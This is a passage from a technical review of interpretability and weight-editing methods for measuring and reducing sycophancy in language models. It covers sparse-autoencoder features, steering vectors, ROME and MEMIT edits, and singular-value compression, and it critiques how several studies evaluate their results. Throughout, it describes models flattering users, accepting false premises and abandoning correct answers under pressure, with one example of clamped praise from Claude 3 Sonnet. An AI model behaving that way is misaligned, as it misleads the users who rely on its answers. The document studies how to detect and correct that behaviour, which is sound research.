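A mean-difference vector contains everything that differs on average between two sets of examples, and a developer can't easily see what that is. With an SAE, the developer can break an activation into separate features and act on one of them. This has reduced flattery and other social forms of sycophancy in experiments on small models. But no experiment appears to have found a feature that reduces agreement with false claims without also reducing agreement with true ones.

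### How an SAE learns its features

To train an SAE, researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and collect its activations at one layer. For each activation h, the SAE's encoder computes the feature values z₁, z₂ and so on, and its decoder turns them back into the approximation ĥ. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. Training adjusts its weights to minimise a loss, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gives in its standard form:

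loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as feature values get larger. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. In a published SAE for layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 91 of the 65,536 features are active at a time.

The penalty causes some of the reconstruction error. If a feature's direction has length 1 and the activation extends a distance x along it, the loss is lowest when the feature's value z is x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the SAE records a component of 1 as 0.8 and drops a component of 0.15. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage but still lose weak components. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values and puts no penalty on their size, while a JumpReLU SAE keeps every value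 above a threshold and sets the rest to zero.

### From a numbered feature to a label and a control

A newly trained SAE contains thousands of numbered but unnamed features. To label a feature, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts such labels. Researchers can also use the logit lens, which multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix to show which tokens the feature would promote.

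A developer who wants to control sycophancy can search the feature labels for it. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) automates this search by giving a language model each feature's description and top tokens and asking whether the feature relates to sycophancy. Alternatively, the developer can compare feature values on texts with and without the behaviour and take the features that differ most. This method doesn't rely on labels, but it needs the same kind of contrasting examples as a mean-difference vector.

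Once the developer has chosen a feature, they can clamp it or add its decoder direction to the activations as a steering vector.

### Features that detect and features that act

A label based on the passages that activate a feature describes when the feature is active, but turning the feature up may have a different effect. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore distinguish input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which change what the model writes. They give each feature an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for it. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most activating tokens that appear among those 20.

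To calculate the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank r with its probability p:

P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P(after) − P(before)

Here |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. A feature scores close to 1 if amplifying it makes one of its own tokens almost certain to come next.

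One feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and with enough amplification the model broke down and repeated "school". A feature at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair. Across Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, features in the early layers typically had high input scores, those in the last third of the layers typically had high output scores, and those in the middle layers tended to score low on both.

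When Arad and colleagues kept only features with high output scores, steered text contained more of each feature's top tokens. This is partly to be expected, because the output score and this measure of success use the same 20 tokens. A better test used a language model to judge whether the text included the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. In the researchers' own runs on Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average score on this test from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, which are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The paper claims a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with lower scores that AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had published for unfiltered features.

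Other filters may work better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) ranked features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which worked better than the output score on three models. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model judge descriptions of both what activates a feature and what it does to the output. It measured steering quality at different levels of coverage (the share of concepts the filter keeps) and reported a 30.5% improvement over the output score. Coverage matters because a filter can raise average steering quality by rejecting difficult concepts, which doesn't help a developer who needs one of them.

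The output score also works poorly for sycophancy, because no list of 20 tokens defines it. A feature that made the model write "brilliant" could score highly, while one that made it accept a false premise in neutral language might score near zero. A developer would have to test such features on whole replies.

### Anthropic's two studies of Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known sycophancy feature comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on passages of sycophantic praise. The researchers clamped it to a high value and prompted the model with a user's claim to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unmodified model pointed out that the saying already existed, whereas the clamped model praised the user extravagantly.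 This showed that the feature could cause flattery, but not that turning it down would remove flattery that arises in ordinary use.

Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues, also at Anthropic, measured the effects of steering more systematically in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). They chose 29 features related to social biases, varied the strength of each, and tested the model on questions about bias and general knowledge. Steering between about −5 and 5 on their scale could change the bias scores without much loss of capability. Stronger steering made the model's answers worse and eventually made the model unusable.

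Features also had effects beyond those described in their labels. A feature for awareness of gender bias changed the model's age bias as well as its gender bias, while a feature associated with neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions with little effect on capability. Both results are reasons to test a feature on more than the behaviour in its label.

The usable range of steering strengths can be much narrower in a small open model. Anthropic briefly released a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and a later replication tried the same with Llama-3.1-8B and an Eiffel Tower feature. Anthropic clamped its feature at 5 to 10 times its highest value on ordinary text, but Llama's output became incoherent well below that level. The best strength for Llama was about twice the feature's highest value on ordinary text, or half the typical length of an activation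 at that layer, but a strength that worked on one prompt could have no effect on another.

The replication used a combined score from 0 to 2 for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and writing fluently. Simple steering scored 0.44, while telling the model to mention the tower scored 1.67. Clamping the feature made Llama mention the tower more often than adding the direction did, without making the text any worse. Using eight Eiffel Tower features from four layers worked only slightly better than using one.

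### Tests against simpler methods

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, compared single SAE features with mean-difference vectors on Gemma-2-9B. When the goal was to answer in JSON, the mean-difference vector succeeded on 97.56% of prompts, the best feature on 43.9%, and adding the word "JSON" to the prompt on 67.07%. When the goal was to write only in lowercase, the vector succeeded on 95.56% and two features on 91.11% and 92.22%. These lowercase percentages are consistent with a test of 90 prompts, in which the vector would have succeeded on three or four more than the features, so the results are close to a tie.

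Xie reports that SAE steering with a strength that faded as the model wrote outperformed mean-difference vectors in mathematics. At constant strength, the model was prone to repeating a single word, as in "Since Since Since". With fading, the feature could start the model on step-by-step reasoning and then stop steering it, similar to adding a guiding word to the prompt. Correcting a model's tendency to agree may require steering for longer, because the model can begin a reply with an objection and concede later.

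*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Steering Target Atoms, a method that combines many features into one steering vector. It keeps the features that activate both more strongly and more often on safe answers than on unsafe ones. It then multiplies each feature's direction by the average difference in its activation between safe and unsafe answers, and adds up the results. The main tests set the cut-offs at the top 35% of values, so the vector mixes many features and can't be interpreted as a single one.

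The researchers tested the method on resistance to jailbreaks and toxic prompts, and used school mathematics questions to check for side effects:

| Model | Safety, no steering | Safety, CAA | Safety, Target Atoms | Maths, no steering | Maths, CAA | Maths, Target Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 60.0% | 79.9% | 83.5% | 67.6% | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, chat | 83.9% | 95.1% | 97.6% | 75.7% | 75.2% | 71.7% |
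| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% | 44.4% | 39.4% |

In the Target Atoms experiments, filtering a vector through an SAE did not make its effects more specific. Target Atoms made every model safer than CAA did, by 1.5 to 3.6 points, but it also lowered mathematics scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points, while CAA barely lowered them. Wang and colleagues describe the side effects as minor, based partly on an overall average that fell from 51.0 to 49.1 for the Gemma chat model. That average combines two percentages with a fluency score of about 5, which makes the drop look smaller. Without fluency, the average fell from 73.9% to 71.0%.

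Automatic feature selection can also make a model's text less coherent. Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a tool called Auto Steer that turned a request such as "be creative" into a set of feature changes. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a week-long project, tested the January 2025 version on two Llama models, using ten goals and 30 prompts per goal. A language model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and behaviour. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed behaviour less than a plain instruction did. Asked for a story about a magical forest, a model steered towards creativity wrote "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas". Adding Auto Steer to the instruction strengthened the behaviour by 0.4 points, but the loss of coherence remained. On the larger model, asking another language model to pick three features worked better than Auto Steer. The study is small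 and the tool has since changed, so these results are only a rough guide.

### SAE features and sycophancy

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for features that increase steadily with sycophancy. They had a model write a neutral reply, then rewrite it three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They kept the features whose average value never fell from one step to the next, and clamped the sycophantic ones to zero in Llama-3.1-8B.

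A judge checked replies to 50 opinion questions for three traits: validating the user, avoiding clear guidance and accepting the user's framing. Each reply's score was the share of these traits that the judge found. Clamping averaged 0.33, the same as the best anti-sycophancy prompt, while a persona vector averaged 0.43. The replies varied widely, and 0.33 was the best result from ten versions of the clamping method, which ranged up to 0.48. The comparison has no unsteered model, so it ranks the methods but doesn't show how much any of them reduced sycophancy. In the paper's example of success, the steered reply chose option C on a question that offered only A and B.

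Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, suggest that sycophancy may arise because chat training teaches a model both that it is addressing someone and that it should please that person. To find features for being in a conversation, they compared replies to instructions such as "Respond to what the user says" with replies to "Continue the following text". They also varied the chat format and whether an opinion belonged to the user or to someone else. For each comparison, they selected the feature whose activation rose most and the one whose activation fell most.

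Adding the direction of the feature associated with plain continuation had these effects:

| Measure | Gemma-2-9B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers abandoned after "Are you sure?" | 75.5%, 73.5% | 72.1%, 67.0% |
| Validation of users in quarrels, points above humans | 50.2, 41.2 | 50.0, 25.4 |
| Acceptance of users' framing in quarrels, points above humans | 24.3, 14.4 | 35.8, 21.6 |
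| Average turns before giving way in a debate | 3.2, 3.8 | 2.8, 3.5 |
| Accuracy on first answers | 71.5%, 71.6% | 60.3%, 60.6% |

Random features at the same layer and strength had no such effect, and the researchers found no meaningful loss of instruction-following or conversational quality. The features hardly affected sycophancy in the versions of these models without chat training, which supports the idea that chat training creates the link. The features affected how the chat models treated people's quarrels much more than whether they kept a correct answer, a rate that fell by only two points in Gemma.

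None of these measures tests whether the model still agrees with a user who is right. The test of abandoned answers leaves out wrong answers that the model should have corrected, so a model that changed its answers less often would score well on it. In a separate yes-or-no test, the user always proposed a wrong answer. Turning up a conversation feature made Gemma say yes 36 points more often, but a feature that makes the model say yes to everything could have had the same effect. The study by Bohacek and colleagues has a similar gap, since most of its questions have no correct answer.

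It may be possible to separate sycophantic from genuine agreement without an SAE. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered with a mean-difference direction for sycophantic agreement on prompts from outside their training set, and changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as genuine agreement. But the model agreed with only 6.2% of true claims before steering, so its genuine agreement had little room to fall. The same contrast between agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones could also be used to select SAE features. Buchan's two-sided test would then show whether clamping those features leaves the model's factual accuracy intact.

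### Misleading labels and scattered behaviour

Labels are an unreliable guide to which features will be useful for steering. In Xie's experiment, the two features that worked for lowercase had labels about audio and punctuation. All three JSON features had labels related to JSON, yet their success rates were 43.9%, 25.6% and 0%. Bohacek and colleagues found that a feature that increased with sycophancy was labelled "List structure markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities", so a search for "sycophancy" would have missed it. They had to generate new labels from their own examples.

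Even with accurate labels, a developer may find no single feature to clamp for a general behaviour, because the sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to split it into special cases. Suppose praise for a poem consists of a general praise component of 1 and a poetry component of 1, at right angles. Two separate features would have values that add up to 2. One feature for "praise for poems" could represent the combination with a value of √2, or about 1.41, and so incur a smaller penalty. The SAE may then learn another feature for praise of computer code, which will not be affected by clamping the feature for poems.

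Some features linked to sycophancy are also linked to other behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* compared the top 100 features for sycophancy with the top 100 for lying and the top 100 for judging whether film reviews were positive. Sycophancy shared 41 features with lying and 24 with judging film reviews, when chance would give less than one in each case. Some of these shared features may therefore help the model evaluate statements in general. Clamping all 100 sycophancy features could make the model worse at recognising false claims, as well as less likely to accept them.

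### Unstable dictionaries and massive activations

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn different dictionaries of features. In an experiment by Paulo and Belrose on Llama-3-8B, only about 30% of features recurred between runs (cited in Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). A developer can still steer with one fixed SAE, but its features are not a unique list of the concepts the model uses. After retraining the SAE, the developer may have to find and test the features again.

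Some of this instability comes from massive activations, a few numbers in the residual stream that become extremely large at certain tokens, often the first. Because of them, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. An SAE can represent this variation with one feature that points along that direction, or with several features whose components in other directions cancel out.

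If the large component is (1,000, 0), one feature can supply all of it, or two features can supply (500, 500) and (500, −500). Training a TopK SAE doesn't favour either solution, so different runs produce different sets of features. Removing one feature from the pair leaves an error of 500 in both numbers. This makes the model's predictions worse, so the feature looks important even though it exists only because of how that SAE divided up the activation.

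Delisle and Tan found this pattern when they ranked features by the damage caused by removing them. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Restoring a penalty on large values should help, because the pair above needs values of about 707 each, or 1,414 in total, while the single feature needs 1,000. On GPT-2, adding the penalty to a TopK SAE raised the share of top features that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Another remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. Even then, only 44% to 68% of each full dictionary recurred, so massive activations explain only part of the instability.

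They also make an SAE's reconstruction look better than it is. If a share w of the variation lies along the dominant direction, and the SAE reproduces that part almost perfectly, then

total unexplained share ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of everything else

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models, standard SAEs missed 12% to 33% of the variation outside that direction. Earlier research cited by Delisle and Tan found that much of an SAE's error is predictable from the activation, so the error is not just random noise. If part of the signal for deferring to a user is in the error, clamping features will not change that part. Arad and colleagues' formula discards the error entirely, including anything useful in it.

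The sycophancy experiments chose features by differences in activation rather than by the damage caused by removing them, so massive activations may have affected the results less. In some models, a developer can also reduce the effect of massive activations by excluding the first token. Excluding it cut the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

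### The case for features that people can inspect

The main argument for SAEs is that a developer can inspect a feature before changing it. Among the features that Bohacek and colleagues linked to sycophancy, some had labels about formal greetings and submissive characters in role-play. From these labels, a developer can predict that clamping the features might also affect politeness or fiction, and test for both. A mean-difference vector could have the same side effects, but the developer would have no labels to predict them from.

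SAEs also need no labelled examples for training, and one SAE can be used for many behaviours. Arad and colleagues' output score needs no examples of the concept either, only a single run of the model for each feature. This reduces the work of collecting examples for simple topics, but so far it has done so less for sycophancy, because Bohacek and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used contrasting examples to choose their features.

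Features can be useful for monitoring a model even if they are poor controls. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), Bohacek and colleagues chose sycophancy features by their descriptions and tracked them through a model's reasoning without changing them. They trained a simple classifier on these features to distinguish sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies. It was right 98.3% of the time, compared with at most 63.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. The comparison favours the classifier, because the correct label was the kind of reply the model had been asked to write, even if it wrote something else. A separate judge gave the supposedly neutral replies an average of 6.0 on a scale from −10 to 10, where 10 is extremely sycophantic, so Gemini may have been marked wrong for correctly identifying flattery.

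## Weight-editing experiments, from single facts to sycophancy

Weight editing can change a single fact in a model, but it works less reliably in free text than early results suggested, and hundreds of successive edits can ruin the model. Some edits that target sycophancy have greatly reduced it on forced-choice questions, but no experiment appears to have shown that the edited models still agree with users who are right.

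### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (rank-one model editing), the method that Meng and colleagues tested alongside causal tracing, treats one MLP matrix W as a store of keys and values. The matrix is the one that writes the MLP's result to the residual stream. Its input k acts as a key and its output Wk as the value stored under that key. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark, and the value adds what the model knows about it to the stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, a developer needs an edited matrix W′ such that

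W′k* = v*

where k* is the landmark's key and v* is a value that makes the model answer "Paris".

Meng and colleagues obtain k* by placing the landmark's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. To find v*, they keep the weights fixed and use gradient descent to adjust the MLP's output at that token until the model gives the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".

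Many matrices satisfy W′k* = v*, and ROME picks the one that least disturbs the values stored under other keys. Let Δ = W′ − W be the change and k₁, k₂ and so on the other keys. Each row δ of Δ adds δ·k to one entry of the output, so its contribution to the total squared disturbance is

(δ·k₁)² + (δ·k₂)² + … = δᵀCδ, where C = k₁k₁ᵀ + k₂k₂ᵀ + …

The row must also satisfy δ·k* = r, where r is the matching entry of v* − Wk*. At the minimum, the gradient of δᵀCδ is proportional to the gradient of the constraint, which is k*. So Cδ = λk* for some number λ, and therefore δ = λC⁻¹k*. Putting this into the constraint gives λ = r/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). Every row is a multiple of the same vector, C⁻¹k*, so the whole change has rank one:

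W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The formula also gives the side effects. Any other key k receives this fraction of the full change:

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Suppose keys have two entries and the first is usually much larger in ordinary text, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For k* = (1, 1), the vector C⁻¹k* is (0.01, 1). The edit then changes the output for a key (1, 0) by about 1% of the change for k*, and the output for a key (0, 1) by about 99%. Both figures would be 50% if the developer ignored C. ROME therefore protects the directions that ordinary text uses most, but has a larger effect along rare ones. Meng and colleagues estimate C from Wikipedia text.

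The main test on GPT-2 XL inserted 7,500 false facts, each into a fresh copy of the model. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. The test also covered similar subjects for which the old answer was correct. The edited models preferred the correct answer for these subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as well, but the resulting models preferred the correct answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time.

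### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT inserts many together by finding a least-squares compromise between the new facts and the existing ones, instead of requiring every new value to be exact. It also spreads the change over several adjacent layers. With five layers, the first makes up a fifth of the difference between the current activation and the desired one, the second a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last layer makes up the rest.

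AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge by confining the edit to directions that other keys hardly use, called the null space. It multiplies the change Δ by a matrix P that removes everything outside those directions. For a protected key k, Pk is zero, so ΔPk is zero and the stored value stays the same. In the two-entry example, P would set the first entry to zero, so the value stored for the key (1, 0) would not change. The protection is approximate because real keys seldom leave a direction unused. It also covers only keys like those in the sample that the developer used to compute P.

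### Why sycophancy has no single key

These methods suit facts because a name such as "Space Needle" produces a similar key in most sentences. The inputs that invite sycophancy share no such name. One user claims that 18 − 12 is 5, another cites a panel of experts who all share the same mistake, and a third hopes for praise of a poem. These inputs produce different keys and call for different answers, so a developer can't choose one v* that encodes the right reply to all of them.

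A rank-one edit could still work if the keys shared a component, such as a signal that the user is wrong. The edit would respond to that signal whatever the topic and push the model towards its own answer. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* offers some support for this. In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same small set of attention heads signalled that a statement was wrong, whether the model was judging it in isolation or under pressure from a user. But when the user gave an opinion on a question with no factual answer, these heads wrote in a perpendicular direction, so an edit that responded only to the first direction would miss opinions. Praise presents the same difficulty, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found that it has a different direction from sycophantic agreement.

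The most important keys to protect are those for a user who is right, but a C estimated from Wikipedia gives them no special protection, because Wikipedia contains few conversations in which a user makes a claim. These keys may be close to the keys for a user who is wrong, in which case they would receive nearly the full change.

A developer could correct false claims one at a time instead of looking for a common key, but that would take a very large number of edits to the same model.

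### Edited models outside the usual tests

Fact editing has done much worse in later tests than in the first ones. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compiled 19,249 questions from three existing factual collections. They took the questions that a model got wrong, edited in the right answer, and let the model reply in its own words. Six editing methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier tests.

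The usual tests of edited models differ from real use in two main ways. First, they use teacher forcing, in which the scorer supplies the correct earlier words of the answer while the model predicts the next one. A model that would have written the wrong first name for "Horacio Coppola" can still earn credit for the surname. Second, the scorer cuts the reply off at the length of the correct answer, which hides anything wrong that follows. One edited model answered "April 1st" and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". Another kept repeating the name of the physicist Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen.

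Yang, Sun and colleagues blame both practices, but for ROME the cut-off mattered far more. On Llama-3-8B, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 96.7%. When a language model judged the replies, letting them end naturally lowered the score from 95.4% to 47.8%. Some of that drop may reflect a base model's tendency to keep writing after it has answered, since the drop was smaller, from 78.3% to 55.6%, when the prompt included added instructions.

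The researchers then made 1,000 successive edits to the same model, as a developer who regularly corrected errors would. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules. The last column shows how well the edited model kept its original answers to unrelated questions.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, free text | 1,000 edits, free text | Unrelated answers after 1,000 edits |
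|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FT-M | 100.0% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100.0% |

ROME and MEMIT made the model effectively unusable. GRACE preserved the model, but its edits rarely worked even once in free text. MEMIT did better when it inserted all 1,000 facts in one batch, though no method exceeded 30% at any batch size.

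ROME's formula suggests why damage builds up over many edits. Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts an unrelated value by 1% of a full change. The shifts add up to ten full changes if they all point the same way, but to about 32% of one if they point in random directions, because the total of random steps grows with the square root of their number. Later edits can also overwrite earlier ones, because ROME computes C once, from ordinary text, and so doesn't protect facts it has already inserted. When Yang, Sun and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 facts in five batches of 20, success on the first batch fell sharply as they added the others.

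Even when a single edit succeeds, the model's answers about related facts may not change to match. ROME changes what the model retrieves when it processes the name "Space Needle", so a question that calls it Seattle's iconic landmark instead can still get the old answer. Meng and colleagues note that changing both directions of an association takes two edits. An edited model may also generate unsupported claims. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, which fits the new field but doesn't follow from the edit.

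These results rule out correcting sycophancy one claim at a time. They bear less on whether a single edit could correct the behaviour as a whole, which needs separate evidence.

### A standard for judging edits to behaviour

An edit can lower a model's sycophancy score by removing the cause of the behaviour or by damaging the model. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) show how to tell the two apart in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, though their experiment studied reasoning rather than sycophancy.

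They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the input along a direction v, writes along a direction u, and has a strength σ, called a singular value. The researchers deleted the largest 1% of these pieces from layers they had chosen using only the weights, before running any behavioural test. For comparison, they made five edits with the same singular values but random directions. They tested four models on five reasoning benchmarks, and the real edit did more damage than the average random edit in all 20 combinations. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of them after correction for multiple comparisons.

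On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, deleting the pieces from the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 17.2 points, while random edits lowered it by 2.6. Further controls matched the deletion's total size and its effect on the scale of the activations. The drop therefore depends on which directions the researchers removed, although other directions may matter too.

An equally convincing experiment on sycophancy would compare the edit with several random edits of the same size in the same layers. It would also measure general ability and check whether the edited model still agreed with users who were right.

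### Task vectors and selective fine-tuning

Task vectors are an earlier way to edit behaviour. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on a task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

Adding τ to a model strengthens what the model learned in training, and subtracting τ weakens it. For a trait such as sycophancy, the developer can train one copy to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then use the difference between their weights. This cancels whatever both copies learned from the format of the examples, much as a mean-difference vector does with activations. The method doesn't need a key or a location, but it can change every matrix that the training updated, so a developer can't tell in advance what else the vector will affect.

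Other researchers choose a small part of the model and train only that part. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) used patching to find the attention heads that most affected whether Llama-2 models changed their answers when told "I don't think that's right", then fine-tuned only those heads. Fine-tuning the whole model also reduced sycophancy, but somewhat weakened its general abilities.

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, choose what to train with the help of SAEs. They built about 20,000 prompts from public question sets, having Gemini add a false belief to each question and write both a sycophantic and a neutral reply. They used about 1,200 of these to train a probe that distinguishes the two kinds of reply by their SAE features. Next, they converted the probe's weights back into the coordinates of the MLP's input and kept the entries with the largest weights,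 about 3% of the total. Finally, they fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to give neutral replies to sycophantic prompts, blocking changes to every weight not connected to those entries. (The paper calls the entries neurons, but they are positions in the list of numbers that the MLP reads and writes, while "neuron" usually means one of its hidden units.)

The table shows the results before and after training. In every row, a higher score means more sycophancy. The percentages in the first three rows show how often the model chose the user's side.

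| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on language research | 91.3%, 50.0% | 98.6%, 83.4% |
| Opinions on philosophy | 90.4%, 50.2% | 98.7%, 60.8% |
| Opinions on politics | 50.2%, 79.6% | 74.2%, 86.1% |
| Open-ended prompts, sycophantic cases | 37.0%, 37.0% | 33.3%, 44.4% |
| Mirroring the user's position | 4.39, 2.68 | 4.25, 1.80 |
| Accepting delusional statements | 2.90, 3.30 | 3.00, 3.43 |

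The paper's own figures don't support its claim that the method lowers sycophancy on the politics and open-ended questions. The politics score rose by 29.4 points in the small model and 11.9 in the large one. On the open-ended questions, the score stayed the same in the small model and rose in the large one. Both models also became more likely to accept delusional statements.

Scores on language research and philosophy fell sharply, but the small model's ended almost exactly at 50%. It may have become neutral, or it may have started choosing the same letter every time. The rise on politics makes neutrality less likely, and a test with the answers in both orders would help settle the question.

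O'Brien and colleagues didn't benchmark general ability, although they warn that training so few neurons can easily make a model forget other things. They also didn't train a random 3% of the entries for comparison. They did try choosing entries with a probe on the ordinary activations instead of an SAE. On the large model, the probe version accepted fewer delusional statements than the SAE version (2.20 against 3.43) but sided with the user more often on philosophy (69.6% against 60.8%). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that using SAE features is a better way to choose which entries to edit.

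As a baseline, they fine-tuned 48 attention heads with the method from *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, and the opinion scores barely changed. This doesn't show much about the original method, which targets cases where a user objects to an answer. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues found that only some of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter when a user states an opinion also matter when a user simply objects.

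### Compressing one MLP matrix

*Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* (Noël, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about editing sycophancy. In ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël attributes the behaviour mainly to the largest singular directions of a single MLP matrix. Noël's edit shrinks those directions and needs no training, examples or extra code when the model runs.

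With a single direction, shrinking its singular value from σ₁ to cσ₁ gives

W′ = W − (1 − c)σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

This is a rank-one edit like ROME's, except that the key v₁ and the output direction u₁ come from the matrix itself. Noël uses a signal-to-noise ratio computed from each layer's singular values to choose the layer and limit the size of the edit. The higher the ratio, the smaller the safe change.

In a companion paper, *Belief Without Justification*, Noël reports that compressing the direction lowered the rate of sycophantic choices by 31 to 77 percentage points, and that the rate kept falling as the compression increased. Amplifying the direction raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The edit failed only on Mistral-7B-v0.3, as Noël had predicted from the model's weights, because the behaviour was spread over many directions. Heavy compression also damaged other capabilities,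 though on one small model, Gemma-4-E2B, a suitable edit both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

An effect in both directions is stronger evidence than a reduction alone, since general damage would not normally make a model more sycophantic when the edit's sign is reversed. If the questions offer two answers, a model that guesses will pick the user's half the time, so guessing alone can't explain a fall of more than 50 points in the sycophancy rate. It could account for part of the smaller falls.

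Neither of Noël's abstracts mentions a comparison with random directions or a test with users who are right. Testing with such users is especially important because Noël chooses v₁ without using any examples of sycophancy. If most inputs have a similar component along v₁, compressing it would act almost like a fixed steering vector and make the model less likely to agree with all users, including users who are right. Shihab and colleagues found that the largest singular directions of a model's matrices can be important for reasoning, which is another reason for caution. However, they deleted these directions across many layers, while Noël shrinks them in one layer.

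It is also unclear how one MLP matrix could be responsible for sycophancy when other researchers have traced it to attention heads. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, silencing a small set of heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy hardly changed (69% to 70%). Both findings could be correct if the heads signal that the user is wrong and an MLP then helps determine how much the model defers. Silencing the heads in a model with a compressed matrix would test this. If the matrix controls deference, the edited model should remain less sycophantic even without the heads' signal.

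### Turning a steering vector into weight edits

Sun and colleagues take a different approach in *Steer2Edit*. They start from a steering vector and use it to decide which attention heads and MLP neurons to edit, and by how much. The vector v is a mean difference between the model's own replies with and without a trait. Each component with an output matrix W gets its own rank-one edit:

ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ

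Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, so the edit changes the output only along the steering direction. The reading direction k̂ is Wᵀv, also scaled to length 1, so the edit multiplies the component's existing output along v by a constant. A fixed steering vector would instead add the same amount for every input, even when the component wrote nothing along v.

The strength λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output. Components that usually write along v get a positive λ, and those that write against it get a negative one. If g is too close to zero, λ is zero:

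λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρs, 0) / (ρ(1 − s))

The settings ρ and s control the overall size of the edit and how many components it leaves unchanged. With ρ = 0.4 and s = 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.15 gets no edit.

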